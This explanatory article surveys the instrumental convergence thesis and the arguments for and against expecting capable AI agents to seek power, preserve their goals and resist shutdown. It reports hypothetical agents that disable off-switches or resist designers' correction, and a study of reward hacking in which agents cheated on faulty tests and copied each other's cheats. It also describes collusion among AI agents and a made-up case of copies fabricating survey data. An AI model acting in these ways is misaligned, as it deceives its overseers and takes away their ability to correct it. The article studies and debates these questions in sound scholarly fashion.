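# Instrumental convergence: why capable agents might seek power, and why they might not

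## What does the instrumental convergence thesis claim?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to want many of the same things as means to those goals, such as continued existence, money, knowledge and influence. It comes from debates about advanced artificial intelligence, where it offers a way to predict a machine's behaviour without knowing its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it and gave it its standard wording in 2012. It has since become a main support for the argument that AI systems might take power from humans, so critics of that argument often focus on it.

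*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of the debate by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money is not part of that goal, but the system could use it to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. A system built to cure a disease could use money too, so systems with different goals can have a use for the same means.

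### Goals, competence and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with a further goal. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes a traveller who wants to get to New York and so buys a flight, checks when it leaves and wakes early to pack. Waking early is an instrumental goal, and few people would still do it if the trip were cancelled. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people value their own survival for its own sake, but an engineer could build a machine that places no final value on survival and still tries to survive so that it can finish its work.

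Instrumental competence is skill at finding and carrying out effective means to a goal, whatever the goal is. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The definition deliberately leaves out wisdom and moral insight. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly and be very intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

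Much of the literature describes a competent agent as one that maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a chess program might count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A risky line of play that wins 40% of the time and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.4, and a safe line that always draws has 0.5, so the program chooses the safe line. If it counted a draw as 0 instead, it would choose the risky line.

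In a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, gave a reason to expect real machines to fit this description. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and ending up no better off by their own lights. Rivals can exploit such preferences for profit, so a machine able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove them. Bostrom is more cautious. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and fixing them takes effort. Expected utility is therefore best treated as a useful idealisation, and how well it fits trained AI systems is a separate question.

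### The orthogonality thesis

If competence is only skill at reaching goals, it doesn't seem to determine which goals an agent has. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a position on one of two perpendicular axes does not fix the position on the other. Bostrom's examples are an artificial mind that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, one that wants only to calculate digits of pi, and one that wants as many paperclips as possible. Carlsmith adds a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and there is no obvious point at which it would discover that it ought to win.

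The thesis is only that these combinations are possible "in principle", not that they are all common. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system without enough memory to hold complicated motives, or a self-modifying mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Carlsmith points out that intelligence and certain goals could still be strongly correlated among the systems people actually build.

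Bales and colleagues discuss an objection from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Müller and Cannon accept orthogonality for skill at means and ends, but argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that includes reflecting on its own goals. They think such a system would not hold on to an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining themselves in this way. The reply seems right that dangerous competence does not need moral reflection, though it is little help in predicting which goals a given machine will have.

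Orthogonality on its own makes a machine's behavior look unpredictable, but Bostrom describes three ways to predict it. We could know which goal the designers successfully gave the machine, know that it is a copy of a human mind and has probably inherited human motives, or work out which means would be useful for nearly any goal. Instrumental convergence is the third approach, and the only one that requires almost no knowledge of the goal.

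### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's five means

Omohundro's version is the bolder of the two. *The Basic AI Drives*, which Omohundro (2007) posted online a few months before its publication in a conference volume, claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will show certain drives, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These drives are to understand and improve oneself, to clarify one's goals and express them as a utility function, to protect that function from change, to protect oneself from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro gave the example of a robot built to play chess. Unless its designers take great care, Omohundro argued, the robot will try to play more chess by resisting being unplugged, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources.

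Years later, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to its core in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If an agent's goal is to play good chess, and it will play none once someone has turned it off, then it should try to prevent that. Omohundro wrote "should" here, where he had said "will" in the talk. Much of the later dispute is about the difference between what an agent has reason to do and what it will do.

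Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but objects to the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not resist. People file tax returns because not filing leads to trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want. Filing taxes is therefore a fairly convergent instrumental goal, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's own list has five entries:

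- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working toward its goal;
- goal preservation (Bostrom's term is "goal-content integrity"), because an agent whose final goals change will probably stop serving the present ones;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and information lead to better decisions;
- better technology, because it gets more of the desired result out of the same inputs;
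- resources, because most projects need matter, energy, space or time.

Bostrom attaches conditions and exceptions to these instrumental goals, and the thesis covers only "a wide range" of final goals and situations. Bales and colleagues note that an agent whose goal is to do nothing would gain little from any of the instrumental goals. Bostrom also limits what the thesis can be used to predict. Even if we can expect an agent to seek resources, it may do so in a way no human would have thought of.

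### From five means to power

Later writers often group the whole list under the word "power". Carlsmith says that each item on Bostrom's list of five increases an agent's power to achieve its objectives, and that one way to think of power is as the number of options an agent has. An agent with more options is more likely to be able to get something it prefers. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), a mathematical treatment, defines power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". By this definition, money is a form of power, and a person in physical restraints has very little power. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to situations in which the agent has more power.

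Some definitions of power make the thesis true but uninteresting. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without any drawbacks. Power is then useful to everyone by definition. But a free supply of birthday candles is useful in the same sense, since having them can never leave anyone worse off, and that is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to hoard candles. Power defined this way also varies with the agent's ends, so a machine's gain need not be humanity's loss. If power instead means having more options, the thesis has real content, but it can fail. More options take longer to consider, and having more of them than one's neighbours can breed resentment.

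Carlsmith's version of the thesis is narrower than Bostrom's and closer to the practical worry. It concerns misaligned behaviour, which Carlsmith defines as unintended behaviour that results from a problem with a system's objectives rather than from a lack of skill. For example, an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns might have a flaw in its objectives that leads it to cut off one of them during certain storms. That would be misaligned and possibly deadly, but it would not be power-seeking. It would become power-seeking if the system hacked into extra computers to plan its electricity deliveries, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith hypothesises that if a system makes plans in pursuit of a flawed objective, and understands how power would help it, then by default we should expect some unintended power-seeking as well. Carlsmith presents this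 as an empirical claim, which could turn out false for systems trained in the right way.

### Three claims of increasing strength

Bostrom's official formulation is a single long sentence with an inference in the middle. In its opening half, certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Then come the words "implying that", and after them the conclusion that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two halves and adds a stronger claim that the argument for catastrophe requires:

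- Goal Realization: there are several things that would make an agent's final goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Gallow distinguishes the first two claims in nearly the same way. Gallow's "convergent instrumental value thesis" is that power, technology and resources would probably be valuable for a superintelligent agent to have. Gallow reserves the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the claim that it would probably be rational for such an agent to pursue them. Thorstad's corresponding claim is about what agents will do, rather than what is rational for them to do. The two coincide for an ideally rational agent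 but may differ for the systems that companies train.

People won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to them. Being a billionaire, for example, would help Gallow with all sorts of ends, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take years that Gallow values more than the money, and it would probably fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what the attempt would require, how likely it is to succeed, and what else one could be doing. Gallow also warns that "the AI will be incentivised to get power" can mean either that power would be useful to have or that seeking it would be rational. A writer can easily defend the first claim and then draw conclusions that depend on the second.

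Thorstad's example, by contrast, removes most of the practical drawbacks and risks. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and will not give these up for money. Goal Realization applies to goals one at a time, but agents usually have several, and a means that serves one goal may violate another.

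Defenders can answer Gallow's billionaire example fairly well. Carlsmith grants that for most people founding a billion-dollar company is not worth the trouble, but observes that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People who look unambitious may be deterred by the effort required, and a very capable machine might need less effort. This reply doesn't address Thorstad's bank robbery example, in which the agent could get the money easily but still declines. To get from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit in a case like that, one has to argue that AI systems will lack the other values that hold people back, or will hold them too weakly.

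Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim, since it concerns how far the pursuit goes. As Thorstad says, nearly everyone seeks some money, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of the world. Bostrom does argue that a superintelligent agent would have reason to keep gathering resources without end, even if it only wanted more digits of pi, provided it had no serious rivals and could travel through space using few resources. The argument depends heavily on those conditions, and Bostrom says that agents without the technology, or with equally strong competitors, may find that such expansion isn't worth the resources it takes.

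### Where the thesis enters the argument for catastrophe

Carlsmith makes the best-known full argument from power-seeking to disaster, using six premises about the period up to 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. The table below lists the premises with Thorstad's short labels and account of where the argument uses instrumental convergence.

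| Premise | Label | Role of the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | Possibility | None |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Incentives | None |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Alignment Difficulty | Leans on it: useful goals that power would not serve are hard to find |
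| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and very damaging ways (say, over $1 trillion of harm in total). | Power-Seeking | Leans on it: power helps with many goals |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | Disempowerment | Needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. | Catastrophe | Needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |

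Carlsmith first put the probability of all six at about 5%, an estimate he described as subjective and highly unstable. In May 2022, he raised it to more than 10%.

The entry for premise 6 depends on how one reads the argument. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so premise 6 is only the claim that permanent disempowerment, if it happened, would be a catastrophe. That is a claim about value, and instrumental convergence has no bearing on it. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which makes premise 6 depend on whatever premise 5 depends on.

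Premise 5 may also not require quite as much as Thorstad asks for. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about what each of a wide range of agents would be likely to do, while Carlsmith's premise requires only that some of the power-seeking scale up "in aggregate". Many systems that each took a moderate amount of influence could satisfy this premise if their gains added up and people could not take them back.

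## Why would agents with different goals want the same means?

The instrumental convergence thesis holds only if some means help with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article from about 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, explains why such means might exist. Suppose you landed on a distant planet and found a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. You wouldn't know what it was for, but you would guess that somebody had built it, because moving energy efficiently is useful for so many projects. Diamonds and paperclips have almost nothing in common, but the best way to carry power to a diamond factory is probably also the best way to carry it to a paperclip factory.

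Bostrom's five means are supposed to be useful in the same way. Each has its own argument, which works only under certain conditions.

### Survival

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to agents in general, provided their goals extend some way into the future.

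How long an agent needs to survive depends on its goal. The coffee robot no longer needs to survive once it has handed over the cup. A researcher who writes as davidad made this point in the title of a 2022 post, *You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow*. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible always has a reason to survive, because there are always more digits to calculate.

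An agent also has reason to protect itself only if the benefits to its goal outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will switch the robot off on its way to the café. Disabling the switch can raise its chance of success by at most two percentage points. If there is a 5% chance that people will notice the tampering and stop the robot, it does better to leave the switch alone. For some goals, survival is no use. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to kill itself and which can do so immediately. One strange goal doesn't refute a claim about a wide range of goals, but Gallow also finds no general bias toward survival in a formal model where the agent's desires are random.

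Bostrom notes that a software agent could switch bodies or make exact duplicates of itself, and might then care little whether any one body or copy survived. It would mainly need something with the same goal to carry on the work. For this reason, Bostrom regards goal preservation as in a sense more fundamental than survival.

### Keeping the same goals

The argument for goal preservation is that an agent with new final goals would probably neglect its present ones. This argument applies only to final goals. For example, a robot that learns the nearest café has closed should drop its instrumental goal of going there.

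Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. Others may refuse to make deals with an agent they can't trust, so the agent could benefit from adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting them verify the change. An agent might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter. People sometimes knowingly accept such changes, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

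Gallow gives a neater counterexample. An agent has to repeatedly press one of two buttons, and at the moment its only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one. The agent could keep its present goal by pressing the right button every time, but then it would never press the left one. If it presses the left button, it will next want to press the right one, and doing so restores its original desire, so it presses the left button every other time. The agent therefore best achieves its present goal by letting that goal change. The set-up is contrived, and Gallow still finds that agents with random desires would be biased toward preserving them.

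A harder question is which agents the argument applies to. Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied this mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They imagine an intelligent program that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The program discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its own utility function with one that gives the maximum score of 1 whatever happens. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future, and the paper compares three kinds of agent.

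| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Does it take into account that a change will alter its later choices? | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference to the result | Seeks it | It ends up caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | Indifferent to it | It damages itself by accident |
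| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Avoids harmful changes | It resists correction by its designers |

The hedonistic agent types the command. In the model, each later step counts for a fixed fraction γ (gamma) of the step before it, so an agent that scores 1 at every step gets a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the total is 10, and no course of action can do better. The agent no longer has any reason to play good chess, though it may have a reason to stop anyone from restoring its old goal.

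The realistic agent doesn't type the command, because it judges the change by its present goal of winning and can see that a future self satisfied with any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best available policy (a rule for choosing actions), any policy it later switches to will be just as good by the original goal. A worse policy would have a lower expected score, so the agent would never choose it. Bill Hibbard reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a definite improvement. The later proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

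An agent will preserve its goal if it can foresee what a change would do and judges the result by its present goal. The proof also assumes that the agent knows which actions would modify it. It covers only changes to the agent's own goal, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that tells it whether it has won. If the designers got the goal wrong, an agent that preserves its goal will resist their attempts to fix it.

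### The timing problem

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis is about means-rationality, because its defenders want it to hold whatever the agent's ends are. But they argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

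Someone who intends to learn the piano and knows that this takes practice, but doesn't intend to practise, is being inconsistent. They can fix this by practising or by giving up the piano. On one common view in philosophy, instrumental rationality rules out only the inconsistent combination and doesn't favour either way of resolving it.

The paper's example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. There is no cake on Monday, and that night she decides to abandon the goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. At no time does she have the goal and fail to eat cake that is in front of her.

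When Southan posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, several critics gave the obvious reply that Ronya made her mistake on Monday, when she still had the goal and could see that dropping it would lead to uneaten cake. One of them, Petr, made the same point with an agent that can take either of two actions. Each makes 10 paperclips, but the second also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. The two actions are equally good if the agent cares only about the next step, but the second is worse if it cares about the total number of paperclips it will make in its lifetime, because it will make no more after its goal changes. Everitt and colleagues call the agent that cares about its lifetime total "realistic."

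Southan answered that the argument doesn't depend on the agent being short-sighted. An agent could foresee that its present goal will fail and consider this irrelevant, because by then it won't have the goal. Southan, Ward and Semler discuss this reply as the "delay objection". They accept that it would normally be irrational for an agent to give up a means it will need later. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure can only come once "it is not the agent's goal".

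Another critic attacked this exception with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall never gets painted. The critic argues that people are means-irrational if they fail to take a necessary means to their goal, whether or not they still care about the goal when the failure arrives. Marian still wanted a blue wall when she ignored the button, and keeping that goal was a necessary means to getting one.

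The critic seems to be right about Marian, if wanting the wall blue means wanting it to end up blue. But an agent can give up some goals without losing anything by its own standards. A person may intend to have a second drink at a party, then lose interest and go home, without being irrational. Southan defines a goal broadly enough to include these, as an end that an agent intends to bring about. One commenter compared goals that an agent can't give up without such a loss to Gandhi's opposition to murder. Gandhi would not agree to become a person who is happy to kill, even though that person would have no regrets.

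Southan also conceded that preserving a goal usually makes success more likely and is usually rational. Southan claimed only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, and made no prediction about what an AI system will do. Southan even found it plausible that AI systems will have self-protecting preferences, but pointed out that this is an assumption about those systems and doesn't follow from rationality alone. That is a fair point against Omohundro and Bostrom, who wanted a prediction that would hold even for very alien minds. It is not much reassurance about particular systems, and some language models have already behaved in training as if they were protecting their values.

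### Better thinking and better technology

Cognitive enhancement is useful because it leads to better decisions. Formal models can measure this benefit for a piece of information by comparing the best decision an agent could make with it to the best decision it could make without it. Suppose the coffee robot knows that one of two cafés is open, but not which, and only has time to visit one. Phoning ahead would raise its chance of success from 50% to 100%, so the call is worth half as much as the coffee. In these models, information never has negative value, because the agent can ignore it, and it has zero value if it wouldn't change any decision.

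Real agents also have to use resources to learn. Bostrom notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own, and that some agents may have goals that involve staying ignorant. He also gives the example of the sea squirt, an animal that stops needing intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. By contrast, Bostrom thinks an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value cognitive enhancement very highly, since it might let the agent shape the whole future.

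Better technology, such as faster algorithms or stronger and cheaper materials, has a similar appeal. But the agent has to obtain the technology, learn to use it and integrate it with its existing tools. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how much the agent will use the technology. A new kind of paperclip machine makes sense for an agent that wants a billion paperclips, but probably not for one that wants a single paperclip this afternoon.

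A more efficient technology can also hurt an agent. Mechanised looms increased textile output, but the Luddite weavers foresaw that the looms would make their skills worthless. Bostrom grants that the weavers may have had good reasons to oppose the machines. So "better" has to mean better for the particular agent in its actual social situation. Even a superintelligence with no rivals might decide against some technologies. For example, if it wasn't sure it would stay stable, it might avoid developing weapons that could be used in a rebellion.

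Gallow gives an example in which all of this fails at once. An agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk to you from the grocery store as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its mind, invent a faster vehicle or gather resources, you would wait longer for your milk. Some preparation could still help, since a minute looking at a map might save ten minutes of driving. But because the goal is modest and urgent, only a little preparation is useful.

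### Resources

Most projects need resources, and Bostrom thinks that even a machine with no interest in social status could have reason to keep gathering them after the point where people are comfortable and often stop. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use outside resources to build defences around it and to run computers that work out how to use the region better.

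Bostrom extends the argument to an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that there are 32 or that they all meet the specification, so it could use more resources to keep checking. Suppose one round of checks raises its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%. An agent that maximises expected utility will take even that tiny gain if no other action is better. So even a goal with a definite end could lead to unlimited resource acquisition.

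The example works only if the extra checks sacrifice nothing the agent cares about. If the agent also cared slightly about saving electricity, or about leaving other people's property alone, it would soon decide that another check wasn't worthwhile. Bostrom states this condition explicitly, but it is easy to forget when retelling the story.

### What does it mean to promote a goal?

An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin examines what "promotes" means, which most of these arguments take for granted. Sharadin argues that on the best available accounts, acquiring extreme amounts of resources doesn't promote most goals.

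The natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin finds problems with several possible baselines. One is the probability of success just before the act. In Sharadin's example, Artie, an academic who wants tenure, has a 95% chance of getting it by publishing regularly, a 75% chance by publishing sporadically, and almost no chance by publishing nothing. Artie is conscientious and will very probably publish regularly, so the overall chance of tenure starts at about 91%. If Artie then decides to publish sporadically, the chance falls to 75%. By this standard, publishing sporadically works against getting tenure, which is absurd because it is far better than publishing nothing.

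Sharadin's solution is to treat promotion as a comparison between two acts. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal. But that is only dangerous if agents have to choose between everything and nothing, and Sharadin suggests that a guaranteed basic income for artificial agents would be enough to prevent them from facing that choice. The worrying comparison is between extreme and moderate resources, and for many goals extreme resources are no better than moderate ones. A dollar is as good as a million dollars for buying a stick of gum, and a vast fortune would get in the way of being middle-class.

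Sharadin also considers another account, in which an act promotes a goal by making the world more closely match it. Owning another dollar doesn't bring the world closer to one in which you have your gum. But this account also has trouble explaining how ordinary preparation, such as saving up for a holiday, promotes a goal. Sharadin says its supporters usually combine it with an account based on probability, which brings back the question of what to compare.

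Defenders can reply that they have open-ended goals in mind, unlike the gum example. Bostrom's standard examples are goals such as calculating digits of pi, where more resources would always seem to help. Sharadin answers that Bostrom would have to show that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are open-ended. Sharadin also argues, much as Gallow does about becoming a billionaire, that having extreme resources might help, but trying to get them is harder than settling for a moderate amount and could fail disastrously.

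Sharadin is right that the comparison matters, and Yudkowsky's article makes much the same point. If you want to be in San Francisco, paying Yudkowsky $20,000 for a plane ticket is better than staying at home, but buying a ticket from someone else for $400 is better still. A strategy is convergent only if it beats doing nothing and there is no better plan that leaves it out.

Yudkowsky thinks resource acquisition passes this test. He says an agent would use all the energy it could get if, for every plan, there were a better plan that used one more joule. This condition plausibly holds if the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, but not if the goal is only to buy gum. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions, but says such an agent would need both a goal it could satisfy with limited effort and a utility function that penalizes large impacts on the world. Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips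 suggests why a limited goal might not be enough. Yudkowsky thinks few of the utility functions that could be written in a simple language would have both features. Sharadin sees no reason to think that open-ended goals are so common. Their disagreement is partly about how to count possible goals, and the answer may tell us little about the goals developers actually give to machines.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a different reason to expect open-ended goals in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence to have perhaps thousands or millions of strange preferences, rather than a single simple goal. If even one of these could never be fully satisfied, the agent would have a use for more resources, even if the rest were modest. In Thorstad's bank robbery example, by contrast, having several goals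 holds a person back. Extra goals restrain an agent if they include concern for other people, but otherwise they may just give it more uses for the money.

### What convergence does and does not predict

Yudkowsky's article also warns against several ways of reading too much into the thesis. The thesis describes what most goals would imply by default, so it has exceptions. If a particular oak tree is very important to you, you won't cut it down for wood, even if an agent with most other goals would.

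Yudkowsky agrees with Bostrom that agents don't need a separate desire for each convergent means, just as people don't need a drive to file tax returns. An extra desire for resources might even hinder an agent that wants only paperclips, by tempting it to hoard metal it could have made into paperclips.

For the same reason, an agent won't always pursue a convergent means. A strong chess program usually seems to protect its pawns, but it will sacrifice one if that gives it a better chance of winning. An agent that generally gathers resources won't necessarily tear down a working paperclip factory for scrap. The same applies to reassuring predictions. Trading with people and respecting their property might help an AI system make more paperclips than doing nothing would, but respecting property rights isn't a convergent strategy if the system could make many more by ignoring them.

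Yudkowsky adds that the thesis describes the range of possible agents and is not a forecast, since developers might deliberately build one that doesn't seek resources. He and Soares are much more willing to make forecasts in their supplement. They predict that a superintelligence would hide copies of itself, build infrastructure that doesn't depend on people, and stop anyone from creating a rival. These predictions require further assumptions about what such a system would want and be able to do. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the means are useful for "almost" any goal, and allow that a superintelligence could care deeply about people.

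An agent also needs some understanding of its own situation before this reasoning applies to it. It won't see more computing power as useful unless it knows that it is a program and that programs like it achieve more with more computing power. Yudkowsky thought that the machine learning systems of 2016 were well short of this. But the article also says that similar behaviour could arise with less understanding. If a system does better whenever it gets more computing power, training may reinforce the actions that led to the increase.

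## How can an agent gain influence through coalitions, automation and persuasion?

An agent could acquire some of Bostrom's five means, such as better reasoning, without help, but a complicated goal usually requires other people to help, or at least not to get in the way. In a March 2022 talk, Carlsmith illustrated human power with pictures of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider, a big mine and a man on the Moon. No one, however intelligent, could have achieved any of these alone.

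Suppose a charity tells an AI agent to get a clinic built in a town. The agent can send messages, run software and spend a modest budget, but it can't lay bricks or approve its own plans. A landowner has to sell it a plot, five of the nine town councillors have to vote for planning permission, and builders, doctors and nurses have to agree to work there. Any of these groups can stop the project by refusing, and some can stop it by doing nothing.

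The agent can form a coalition with people or AI systems that have what it lacks, automate some of the work so that it no longer needs the people who would have done it, and persuade people to choose differently. A good human project manager would do all of this too, and none of it is sinister in itself. It bears on instrumental convergence because an agent that wanted a school or a casino could use much of the same influence, and because contacts, software and a good reputation remain after the clinic opens.

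### Coalitions

Each member of a coalition contributes something the others lack, and each must expect a better result from joining than from staying out. Suppose three councillors already support the clinic, and two more will vote for it if the building includes a pharmacy and the agent pays for a bus stop. The agent agrees and has the five votes it needs. But the clinic now costs more, and either of the two councillors can still defeat the plan if the agent breaks the deal. The agent gained influence over the council's decision by letting these councillors shape the clinic. It also can't count on the same five votes for its next project, since the councillors joined for their own reasons.

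An AI agent could also work with copies of itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that software is easy to duplicate, which spreads the huge expense of training one system over millions of instances. If all the agents want exactly the same outcome, none of them gains by lying or deviating, so one can announce its plan and the others can follow. The clinic agent wouldn't need to win the support of such copies with a concession like the bus stop.

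Agents with the same goal can still fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which tell them to move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Agents with different goals also have to restrain themselves. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark in which models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

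The models in both tests are well out of date. Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents with identical goals to become rarer as models get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about collusion, in which agents cooperate although people want them to compete, because greater ability could make it worse. Suppose the clinic agent asks three building firms for bids, and each firm has an AI agent that sets its price. All three firms could profit if their agents kept prices high. Hammond and colleagues cite algorithmic collusion in the German retail petrol market as a historical example.

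In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how one agent's misconduct affects its teammates. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. In each experiment, agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but the only way to pass was to write code that cheated on the test, which the instructions forbade.

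When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the set-up, since other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

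It would be a stretch to call this an alliance, because the agents made no agreement and gained no lasting power. Teammates copied the cheat about as often when the cheating agent also posted a message recommending it (53 of 84) as when it didn't (54 of 84). They seem to have responded mainly to the record, in which an "accepted" label suggested that cheating was allowed and the code showed them how to do it. Seeing the code may have had a considerable effect, because many agents copied cheats that had failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

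Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one team experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

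Something similar could happen with the clinic. Suppose one of the agent's copies invents a traffic survey for the planning application, and the council's automated checker accepts it. The copies working on the noise and flooding surveys might then do the same, without any of them proposing a conspiracy. A coalition that set out to take control from people would need much more coordination, because its members would have to agree on an aim, trust each other to keep to it, and hide it from any agent inclined to report them. Bad behaviour also spread among agents in some 2026 incidents, though the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

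### Automation

Automation lets an agent get work done without needing workers to agree. Suppose the town's only architect won't design the clinic unless it goes on land that the architect's family owns. An agent that can produce the drawings itself can refuse this condition and choose another site, so the architect loses the bargaining power that came from being needed.

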